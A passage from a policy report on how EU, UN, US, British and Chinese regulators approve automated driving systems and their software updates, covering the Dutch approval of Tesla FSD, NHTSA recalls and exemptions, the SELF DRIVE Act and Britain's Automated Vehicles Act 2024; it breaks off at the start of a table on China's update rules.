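The most detailed criticism has come from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for fewer road deaths. Six days after the approval, it sent the RDW nine questions, published as *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). In the first, it asked for public evidence that the system adds to the safety provided by automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping aids, which are already compulsory in the EU. ETSC cited American insurance research from 2024 that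 found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

ETSC also asked how the car can tell that a driver's hands are available if one is holding a phone, how much hands-off driving slows reactions, and how the RDW had assessed overreliance that builds up over weeks or months. It asked whether the system had been tested in other member states and at night, and whether the RDW knew of two investigations by NHTSA in the United States. One is examining whether the system runs red lights, and the other whether it fails to warn the driver when glare or something else impairs its cameras.

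The RDW's public explanations describe how it tested the system, mention busy city traffic and extreme weather, and set out the monthly reporting. They do not include the data or a measurement of how drivers behave after months of use. The RDW has also become more cautious about its main claim. In April it described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June as "at least as safe".

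Reuters reported in June that Tesla had presented misleading safety statistics to the RDW and other European agencies. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, denied in parliament that the RDW had relied on them for its approval, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, which carried the Reuters story. His denial is consistent with the RDW's account of its own test runs, but the RDW did use Tesla's data, which it says it validated, to compare cars with and without the system.

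In a letter of 12 June 2026, ETSC then urged the other governments' transport ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered ETSC's questions and there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads. ETSC also asked who would investigate a serious crash. Europe has no equivalent of the American NTSB, which began an investigation on 24 June after a Tesla reportedly in self-driving mode crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. ETSC (2026) argues that such crashes need the kind of independent investigation that follows an aviation accident, because a software failure implicates every car that runs the same system.

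On 1 July a Swiss official asked whether the RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. The RDW replied that if a situation arose in such a country, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it. This arrangement is weak because the software is the same everywhere, and ten near misses spread over ten countries would be easy to overlook unless one authority collected all the reports.

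None of ETSC's nine questions was about how the RDW would treat the next software release. Yet most of the evidence ETSC requested, for example on reaction times or night driving, would describe only the software version that produced it.

### The EU vote

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised the Dutch approval by the end of June. They relied on the RDW's assessment, although the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was examining the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

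EU-wide approval requires a qualified majority, which means at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Three more countries would be enough only if the 15 together met the population threshold, and recognising the approval at home does not commit a country to vote for it. If the EU refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

The committee of member states had discussed the application at two meetings without voting. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, with no reason given. The draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also treated a vote as possible but not certain.

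*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported on 2 December that the European Commission wants further safety changes before it grants approval across the EU. The member states are therefore judging a system that has already changed since the RDW's original assessment and will have to change again. It is sensible for the Commission to use the vote to require changes, since it would lose that influence afterwards. But each change makes the software that drivers in 27 countries would receive less like the software that the RDW spent 18 months testing.

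### The EU's regulation for driverless vehicles

Regulation 2022/1426 of the European Commission (2022) applies to vehicles with no human supervising them. Under this regulation, an authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and validation as well as the vehicle. The regulation originally covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves in prepared car parks.

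Updates to automated vehicles go through the same process as updates to other cars, because EU law has required all new cars to comply with UN Regulation 156 since July 2024. The manufacturer assesses whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, and the approval authority becomes involved if it does. Replacing a laser sensor with a camera would clearly take a vehicle outside its approved type, but the EU's definition of a type leaves the manufacturer to judge whether retraining a neural network does so.

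The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation on 3 March 2026 with an act that refers to the UN rules on steering and on the braking of passenger cars. A driverless vehicle also needs approvals of that kind, so one update can affect several approvals at once. For example, if the company changes how hard the taxis brake, it might have to review both the braking approval and the driving approval. Each approval has its own documents and may have its own software number.

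### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first general rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Gardner (2026) of the law firm Shoosmiths, who gives that date for the global technical regulation. The forum produced two texts because its members belong to two agreements. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Those countries can write the regulation into their own law.

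Regulation 185 has no legal force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not yet apply the rules, is not bound by them. UN News had expected the rules to take effect earlier, about a month after the June vote.

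The two texts have the same four main parts. The first is an audited safety management system. The second is a safety case, which must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The third is testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, with evidence that each test environment is credible. The fourth is in-service monitoring, under which manufacturers report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data about the system's performance.

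When the forum considered the drafts in March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the rules suitable for many kinds of driving system, but it also changes how an authority extends an approval. After a change to the brakes, the authority can repeat a standard stopping test. It has no equivalent test for a retrained detector, so it has to judge whether the safety case still holds. That takes more time and expertise, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same release.

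In the earlier example, the revised safety case for release B would have to address the 80 pedestrians the new detector misses. If it did not, the authority might first learn of the problem from an in-service report after the release.

In September 2026 Britain pointed out that the regulation contains some requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some authorities could interpret these gaps more strictly than others. A separate guidance document should reduce such differences by suggesting, for instance, what evidence would satisfy a requirement and how manufacturers should explain their idea of a competent and careful driver. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*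 (2026), so the regulation could be in force for about two months without it.

Countries that accept an approval will also depend on the country that granted it. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would apply to authorities that receive an approval. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one. The granting authority's view of what counts as a significant change could therefore determine which software updates are used on roads in dozens of countries.

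Developers that supply driving systems to several carmakers would complicate this further. Britain has suggested examining whether authorities could approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, as they already do with tyres and lamps. An authority would then not have to assess the same software again for each car model. But a single update could reach several brands. The British paper lists unclear legal responsibility and the possible withholding of information among the difficulties. Judging an update requires both the carmaker's knowledge of the brakes and the supplier's knowledge of the network.

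### The deleted paragraph and the missing thresholds

An earlier draft of the rules had a paragraph on validating software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed deleting it on 28 November 2025, saying it should have been removed when the drafting group approved an earlier set of proposals. Those proposals were apparently Britain's 16 October draft provisions on cyber security and software updates, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) links to the deletion. The stated reason was therefore that new provisions had already replaced the paragraph.

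Manufacturers must still validate their updates despite the deletion. Regulation 156 requires them to record that each update passed verification and validation, and the safety case must describe the current system. Neither requirement specifies how much validation is enough or when a manufacturer must ask for permission.

The drafting group has listed that subject for a second phase of work, under the heading "system updates and thresholds". The heading suggests that the group will discuss how large a change must be to trigger a further duty, perhaps a new assessment. In May 2026, a month before the vote, the item was already among the deferred work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The current list gives each item a lead, a priority and a status, but no reason for leaving this one until after adoption.

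The answer will depend partly on how regulators treat end-to-end models, whether countries recognise each other's audits of safety management, and how leading indicators are used. The European Commission's paper on safety performance indicators, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two leading indicators on an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

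A threshold for updates could use measures of this kind. For example, a developer might run the old and new releases through the same scenarios and have to seek approval if the new one followed other vehicles noticeably more closely. But a score of 88% for telling crashes from ordinary driving does not show that a measure could tell a slightly worse release from a slightly better one, and measuring following distance would not have detected the problem with the school buses. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI models instead of re-approving updated models.

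The second-phase group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Regulation 185 will have taken about a year to go from delivered proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a UN threshold for software updates would apply from around January 2030. Until then, manufacturers and approval authorities will have to decide where that threshold lies case by case.

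## What can United States regulators do without approving vehicles in advance?

Under American self-certification, a manufacturer planning a major update has no approval to extend. NHTSA can write new standards, investigate defects, order recalls and demand information. It can also set conditions when a company wants an exemption from a standard. Most of these powers affect a release only once it is driving among the public:

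| Power | When NHTSA can use it | What it means for a new release |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Before sale, for all manufacturers | No standard yet covers how an automated system drives |
| Investigate defects | Once there are signs of a fault | The release usually stays in use during the investigation |
| Order a recall | After finding a defect or a breach of a standard | The company writes the remedy, usually another release |
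| Demand reports | At any time | Companies report crashes after they happen |
| Set exemption conditions | When a car cannot meet a standard | NHTSA can oversee the driving system, but only in exempted cars |

### A standard for brakes but none for driving

NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains that a company generally doesn't need the agency's permission to add an automated driving system to a car that meets the existing standards. The company still has to obey state and local law.

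In June 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting the brake standard to cars without pedals. The cars would still have to stop within the existing distance, but testers would measure from the moment the computer sends the braking command, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a retrained detector misses a pedestrian, the computer never sends the command, and the brakes still meet the standard. NHTSA treats the decision to brake as "an independent question", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

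The standards also apply mainly up to a car's first sale. After that, federal law forbids the manufacturer from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard required. An update that switched off the brake warning light could break this rule, but one that made the car worse at recognising pedestrians would not, because no standard requires it to recognise them.

NHTSA began work on performance standards for automated driving in March 2026. By law, a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and the test must let a manufacturer determine whether its car complies. These requirements are easy to meet for stopping distance but hard to meet for good judgement in traffic. In January 2025, the agency had written that the data, methods and metrics for such standards did not yet exist.

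NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help develop the standards, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The consortium would end about six months later, so the agency may have to write the standards before the research is complete.

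A first standard will probably consist of fixed scenarios, much like Liu's licensing test, and companies could tune their software to those scenarios. NHTSA will also have to decide whether a manufacturer must certify every later release or only the car as built. If only the car as built must be certified, the standard will have the same gap as the brake test.

### A recall, from warning letter to update

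In July 2026, Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. After the letter, Zoox recalled 105 of its driverless taxis to update their software. The company said the vehicles might not detect heavy smoke, particularly in active emergencies, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

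A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, describing the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. It must also repair the vehicles free of charge. A carmaker also has to write to every owner, but Zoox runs its own fleet, so it can install an update without waiting for owners to respond.

If a company refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA can make an initial finding of a defect, hear the company's objections and order a recall. The agency seldom needs to use this process. Tesla, for example, agreed to disable its rolling-stop feature after two meetings with NHTSA.

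Zoox's remedy for the smoke fault was another release of its driving software. The law requires a company to tell NHTSA about its remedy but not to wait for the agency to approve it. Tesla in 2021 and Waymo in 2025 installed their corrections before filing the recalls, so NHTSA could not have checked them first. NHTSA can investigate a remedy later and order the company to do more. In the school-bus case, it opened an investigation of the remedy about a year after Waymo finished updating its fleet.

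This procedure lets companies fix urgent faults quickly, but the fix gets no more outside scrutiny than the faulty release did. Retraining a detector to recognise smoke, for example, might also change how it reacts to a pedestrian in fog.

### The crash-reporting order

Before 2021, NHTSA heard about crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that volunteered the information. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or certain Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the current version, in force since June 2025. Under this version, companies no longer have to report some kinds of crash that seldom led to further action. They also no longer have to duplicate another company's report or file a monthly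 report when they have had no crashes.

From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. The agency publishes the reports and follows up on them with the companies. Between June 2025 and July 2026, this contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

In May 2026, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which operates automated cars in Texas, after reviewing the company's crash reports and video footage. Covington reports that each crash involved changing lanes, responding to vehicles ahead, or responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. These are basic driving skills that a test before deployment would be expected to cover. The reporting order worked as NHTSA intended, but it revealed these problems only after the cars had crashed.

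The order would not have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault, because driving past a stopped bus is not a crash. It is also of little use for comparing two releases, because a list of crashes does not include the miles each release drove.

NHTSA is preparing a rule to make crash reporting permanent. The rule could also require companies to report mileage for each software release, which companies with driverless taxi fleets already need to record for their own monitoring.

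### AV STEP and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration proposed a programme called AV STEP, under which NHTSA would have examined the driving system itself. The programme had one level for vehicles with trained staff ready to intervene and another for vehicles without them. Applicants would have needed an independent assessment of their safety case and of how well they followed industry standards. The agency would then have set terms for each company's operations.

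Participants would have filed reports periodically and after specified events, and the agency would have published much of the information. The plan also required "update reporting" and included a procedure for amending a company's terms as its system developed.

Acceptance would have meant that the company had sound engineering processes and enough resources to manage safety problems. NHTSA said acceptance would not be an assurance of safety, because existing tests could not conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe.

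The programme's main weakness was that it was voluntary. A company whose cars already met the federal standards could deploy them without joining, so it would have taken on an assessor and extra reporting mostly to gain public trust. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, predicted that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and about how the programme would fit with state rules.

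NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, partly because it expected few companies to join. Low expected participation is a good reason to abandon a voluntary programme, but it does not count against requiring independent assessment of every company.

### The conditions of Zoox's exemption

Zoox's taxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so the company had to ask NHTSA for permission before it could charge for rides. The agency exempted the taxis from parts of eight standards, including those on mirrors, windscreen wipers and brakes. The exemption lasts from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, 2026).

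Zoox must report crashes and cases in which its taxis stop inappropriately on the road. It must keep all its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the taxis operate. It may not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

The most unusual condition lets NHTSA change the terms of the exemption. The agency used to set terms for exemptions infrequently, and they stayed the same for the life of the vehicles. It now finds fixed terms impractical for automated vehicles, whose software and operating conditions keep changing. Zoox therefore also has an "operational authorization" suited to what its system can do now. The company can ask NHTSA to widen it, and the agency can revise its terms if safety problems appear.

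This is the closest American equivalent to the adjustable permission that Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed. NHTSA's example of a later change is the expansion of a small, slow service that also gains new capabilities. Retraining a detector for use on the same streets fits that example less well. If Zoox updated its software every six weeks, it would carry passengers using about 17 releases during the two years. The value of the condition will depend on how many of those releases NHTSA examines closely.

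The agency granted the exemption because it found the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met the waived standards. Morrison said Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to ensure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The finding was therefore more about the missing equipment than about how the vehicle drove.

Zoox was already giving free rides under a demonstration exemption from August 2025. Under that kind of exemption, NHTSA required separate permission for every additional vehicle, even one of the same model. This requirement limits how many people an experiment can endanger, but an identical car doesn't introduce a new kind of fault the way a new software release can.

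NHTSA has this degree of control only because Zoox left out the steering wheel. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals and have not needed such an exemption, although software drives them just as fully. NHTSA is also rewriting its standards to accommodate cars without manual controls, and says that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. It would then lose its best means of overseeing a driving system as it changes, unless it finds another legal basis for the conditions.

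### The UN regulation and new guidance

NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN technical regulation in January 2026 and received more than sixty, which were generally supportive. The United States voted for the regulation in June, but it has no legal force there unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rule-making.

The United States would find it hard to adopt the whole regulation, because its safety cases and audits require judgement, while American standards must be written in objective terms. NHTSA could more easily require a manufacturer to have a safety case with specified contents than require the case to be convincing.

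At the end of July, NHTSA also opened two consultations. In one, published on 31 July, it requests comments on guidance for companies seeking exemptions. It later extended the deadline by 30 days at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. For the other, it opened a new public docket for suggestions on its safety guidance for developers, which it is now updating. It last updated that guidance in 2017 and added a supplement in 2020.

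The safety guidance will cover interactions with emergency workers, safety management systems, remote assistance, and what vehicles do after a crash. The Cruise dragging and the Zoox smoke fault are clear reasons to include emergency workers and behavior after a crash. Software updates are not a separate topic, though the advice on safety management could include how a company decides that a release is ready. The guidance would not be binding, so companies could ignore it.

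### The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress, would make safety cases compulsory. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2026. Under the bill, a manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system, or put one into commercial use across state lines, without making a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

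The safety case would have to describe the hardware, software, backup systems and operating conditions. It would also have to include the manufacturer's hazard analyses, its safety results and the criteria for judging them, which the manufacturer would set itself. It would have to explain how the vehicle handles vulnerable road users, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys traffic law, and comes to a safe stop when necessary.

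The government would see the safety case only if it asked for it. NHTSA can already demand information from manufacturers, so the main gain is that manufacturers would have to produce the document. An investigator looking into a series of crashes could compare the company's earlier claims with what happened, instead of relying on an explanation written after the crashes.

It is unclear whether an update would require a new safety case. The bill gives NHTSA until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring one for "each ADS version", but does not define a version. There are at least two plausible readings:

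| | A version is one software release | A version is a generation of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian detector | New safety case | No new safety case |
| New sensors and computer | New safety case | New safety case |
| Safety cases a year, with a release every six weeks | Eight or nine | Perhaps none |

The first reading would be one of the strictest update rules in any country, at least on paper. The second would let a company rely for years on evidence about software it had replaced. The bill does not separately require companies to revise a safety case after a change or to tell NHTSA about it. The agency could define "version" when it wrote the standard, and companies would have good reason to lobby for the second reading.

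A sensible definition would cover every release but let a company reuse the parts of its safety case that the update did not affect. For example, a company that retrained a detector could reuse its description of the brakes.

The bill would also replace the crash-reporting order for automated driving systems with a national database of serious crashes. Companies would have to report a crash within 30 days of it happening or 10 days of learning about it, whichever was later. If a company released new software every six weeks, it might replace the software involved in a crash before NHTSA heard about the crash.

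Companies would also report their total mileage every quarter for five years, which would let the agency calculate crash rates. However, the bill does not require them to break down that mileage by software release, and it does not list the software version among the details for crash reports.

### What the states would keep

States currently have more control than NHTSA over whether a driverless service may begin. Even with its federal exemption, Zoox needs permits from two California agencies before it can charge passengers in San Francisco, as Walford (2026), in *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*, explains. The SELF DRIVE Act would limit that control through pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override conflicting state rules:

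| State rule | Under the bill |
|---|---|
| Traffic laws, registration, inspections and insurance | The state keeps them |
| Lawsuits over injuries | Injured people can still sue |
| A safety-case requirement identical to the federal one | The state may enforce it |
| A ban on selling vehicles that have a safety case | Federal law overrides it |
| Separate reports to the state on serious crashes | Federal law overrides them |
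| Supervised test miles before a deployment permit | Unclear |

The provision in the last row could determine what happens to California's permits. A state may not prohibit a manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling a system that has a safety case or introducing it into interstate commerce. A taxi company could argue that 100,000 compulsory test miles amount to a partial ban. California could answer that it regulates how vehicles operate on its streets, not whether anyone may sell them. The courts would probably have to settle the dispute.

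If the companies won, California could no longer require a safety case review before driverless service began. Uniform rules would save companies from repeating paperwork in each state, but one authority would have to do the checking for the whole country, and the bill does not require NHTSA to check anything before deployment.

### Prospects in the next Congress

In February, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee (Abbott, 2026, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify*). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it. She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

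The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, so a new version would probably have to leave more power to the states or require more data from companies. President Trump would still have to sign it, and his administration wants a single national standard. A compromise is possible because a stronger federal check would make it easier for Democrats to accept weaker state powers.

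Congress may regulate automated lorries before automated cars. In May, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved a surface transportation bill with safety rules for automated commercial vehicles. It would let the federal agency for lorries and buses override some state rules, but would not require NHTSA to write similar safety rules for cars. In November, petitioners urged Democrats to drop the bill. The party's incoming transportation leader in the House discouraged hopes of a better one (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

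### Whether approval before sale would work better

Safety groups object that the public encounters the software before an independent reviewer has examined it. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety on a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, Brooks (2026) complained that companies could start a commercial service without public notice or even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

Todd Spencer, who leads an association of independent lorry drivers, made a similar objection in March. He wrote that driverless lorries weighing 80,000 pounds would operate on the "unverified assertions" of companies with a financial interest. He also noted that regulators keep removing self-certified electronic logbooks from their list of authorised devices. His members have an economic interest in keeping drivers in lorries, but the record he cites is relevant. An inspector could have checked the logbooks against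 written specifications in advance, but nobody has an equivalent specification for good driving.

That missing specification is also the best argument against approval before sale. Kalra and Paddock's estimates imply that a company cannot drive enough test miles before deployment to show statistically that its vehicles would reduce deaths, and NHTSA concedes that no other available method is conclusive. The agency would therefore have to approve vehicles based on a safety case and a limited set of tests. Passengers might take its approval as a guarantee, and a company could cite it in court after a crash.

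Industry groups object mainly to the burden. The ACES Mobility Coalition said that even the voluntary AV STEP programme would add unnecessary reporting and restrictions without any meaningful safety benefit. This objection is unconvincing against a single assessment before the first driverless service, because a responsible developer needs a safety case anyway. It is stronger against approving every update, because ten companies each releasing an update every six weeks would send NHTSA about 87 applications a year, some of them for urgent fixes.

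Scholars have proposed using existing powers more forcefully. Wansley's recall restrictions would limit the harm during an investigation, but NHTSA would have to discover the fault first. Koopman favours negligence lawsuits, but these would also come after the first injury.

An independent check before a company first removes the human driver is worth doing, even though it could not prove the vehicle is safe. It would catch major weaknesses, such as failing to stay stopped after hitting someone, if the assessor thought to test for them. NHTSA cannot require such a check for cars that meet existing standards unless Congress gives it the power.

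NHTSA could do more about later releases under existing law. It created the crash-reporting order using its power to demand information, and could probably use the same power to require a short notice of each major release. The company would state what had changed, which scenarios the old release passed and the new one failed, and how many vehicles would receive the update first. NHTSA would not have to approve or delay the release. But if a company reported that its new detector missed 80 pedestrians the old one had found, the agency could ask about them while the software was in 20 taxis instead of 500.

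## How do Britain, China and Japan decide which updates need permission?

Britain, China and Japan all require official permission before a company can put an automated driving system on the road, so each has to decide which updates go beyond the permission already given. China and Japan have had rules on this for several years. Britain passed its law in 2024 and is still writing the detailed rules. The review that led to the law is the best guide to how Britain may treat updates.

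### A British question about Luxembourg

The British government asked two law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review the law on automated vehicles. Their third consultation, *Automated Vehicles* (2020), proposed that a company whose cars depend on maps should have a legal duty to keep those maps current. It noted practical obstacles. Local authorities often did not publish changes to traffic restrictions in a computer-readable form, and about 10% of motorways and 42% of other main roads lacked a reliable 4G signal.

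The Commissions also asked who should approve an update made only for Britain. For example, the authority in Luxembourg might approve a car and certify, among other things, that it obeys British traffic law. If Britain then changed that law and the manufacturer adapted the software, should a British regulator be able to approve the new version, or should the manufacturer have to return to Luxembourg? According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), 26 of 47 respondents favoured the British regulator, 16 opposed the idea and five gave other answers.

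Some respondents had technical doubts. Highways England, which ran the main roads, thought that even an update for one country might interfere with the underlying software and cause an accident. The insurer Direct Line asked what would happen when the car went abroad, and suggested using the car's location to confine the update to Britain. Others worried about undermining the international system. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company, wanted British regulators to approve only updates that affected Britain's own decision about whether a car could drive itself. If an update invalidated the international approval, the manufacturer would have to return to the authority that granted it.

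Several respondents wanted a threshold for deciding which updates need approval. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle-testing centre, wanted software to go through international approval if it would "materially impact the driving task", and asked for an agreed definition of that phrase. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubted that authorities could approve every change. He thought it more important to register them all, so that a regulator could look back at them if something went wrong. A register would cost little and would show which release a car was running, which the Austin school district could not find out when it counted Waymo's violations.

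The small majority for British approval is a poor guide to how Britain should treat most updates, because the question was about software for one country. A company would normally send an update such as a retrained pedestrian detector to every country where it sells the car.

### What the Law Commissions recommended

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended two stages before a car may drive itself. In the first, an authority gives the vehicle technical approval under either the UN system or a new British scheme. In the second, a British authority decides whether the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and whether a suitable company takes responsibility for it.

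Britain needs the second stage partly because it has limited control over the first. The UN agreement obliges it to accept approvals from other member countries and forbids it to demand further tests or documents on matters those approvals cover. A British rule requiring full revalidation after every update would therefore conflict with the agreement wherever a foreign authority had already approved the same points. If Britain thinks another country has misapplied the rules, it can negotiate and then go to arbitration. It can also check matters that foreign approvals don't cover, such as whether the updated car obeys British road law.

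The company responsible for the car is called the authorised self-driving entity, and may be the carmaker, the software developer or a partnership of the two. Under the recommendations, it needs a good reputation and enough money to pay fines and organise a recall. It submits a safety case signed by a senior person, and must then keep its cars driving safely and legally throughout their lives, updating them where necessary.

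The Commissions also wanted a regulator for cars already on the road that could order the company to correct a fault. Of the 65 respondents to a question about ordering updates and better information for users, 51 agreed. Five AI, a British developer, warned that a regulator who dictated a particular repair could cause a regression elsewhere. HORIBA MIRA gave the example of a car that fails to stop for dogs, where a careless correction could make it stop for paper bags as well and hold up traffic. The Commissions accepted the point and recommended that, on technical matters, the regulator should specify the result and leave the method to the company.

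None of their recommendations on authorisation or safety in use would require the company to get permission before releasing each update. The company would decide whether an update was ready, and the regulator would act if the cars then drove badly. This is quick and makes one company clearly responsible, but the regulator has to rely on that company's judgement until there is evidence of how the updated cars drive on the road.

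Updates also complicated the choice of regulator. Twenty-nine respondents wanted separate bodies for initial approval and later supervision, while 15 wanted a single body. Those who preferred separate bodies mainly argued that the two jobs are different and that separation would avoid conflicts of interest. The law firm Mills & Reeve said software updates did not clearly belong to either job. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, favoured one body because much of a car's apparent safety at approval would depend on future updates. The Commissions left the choice to the government.

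### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this plan closely. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle if it passes the "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can use that feature to do so safely and legally. The authorisation specifies each feature, where and in what circumstances the vehicle may use it, and whether it needs a person in the vehicle who can take over.

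The authorised company has general responsibility for ensuring that its cars continue to pass the test. This duty applies to every release, including those the authority has never seen. If a new release fails to stop for pedestrians whom an earlier release detected, the company can be in breach even if the update did not change the authorised area or any listed function.

The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and can demand information from the company. It can fine the company, issue a compliance notice requiring it to put something right, or issue a redress notice requiring it to make amends to people affected. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to give false safety information or withhold information it should have provided. A company that concealed the 80 pedestrians its new detector missed could therefore be prosecuted as well as lose its permission,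 if the regulator had asked for such results.

The transport secretary can also vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The company may agree to this, as when it wants to serve a larger area, but its agreement isn't needed if, for example, the cars no longer pass the self-driving test or the company is not meeting its obligations. Varying an authorisation is especially useful after a bad update, because the government could narrow the permission, as Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed, instead of withdrawing it.

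The Act sets no threshold for which software changes need a new assessment. Ministers could set one in the detailed authorisation requirements or rely on the company's general duty. Until they choose, nobody can tell whether Britain will check a retrained detector before or after it reaches the public.

### The British rules still to come

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, contains a draft of the statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must have particular regard to when authorising a car. The draft sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. It has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The department had yet to consult on the authorisation process itself.

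Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence suggested using the statement to require software updates. The department thought many of the additional issues respondents raised belonged in other parts of the framework, so the draft concentrates on whether a car passes the self-driving test in the first place. One proposed principle is that a car should stay within the limits of its authorisation, including its geographical limits. The British system therefore clearly has a place for updates that widen the operating area, but it is not obvious where updates that change a car's behaviour within the existing area fit.

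The draft describes safe driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The agencies for driving tests and vehicle approvals have developed a related assessment framework, initially for commercial pilots, based on the one that driving examiners use. Assessors could apply the same behavioural test to a modular system, an end-to-end model or a later release of either. But a release could perform well on an examiner's route and still have a rare fault like the one Waymo had with school buses.

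The government must also assess each year whether the self-driving fleet's performance is consistent with the principles. A company that released software every six weeks would run eight or nine versions a year. As with Waymo's overall crash record, an annual average could hide one bad release unless the company reported miles and incidents for each version.

Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The protection of marketing terms has moved faster, with the government publishing its response in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Much of the rest of the regime still depended on secondary legislation. Britain therefore has a law that could handle updates flexibly, but no record of authorised cars receiving them.

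### Three routes for an update in China

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicle models companies may make and sell. In 2021 it ruled that companies may not use software to add or update automated driving functions without approval. Its filing rules of April 2022 divide updates into three groups:

| What the update changes | What the company must do first |
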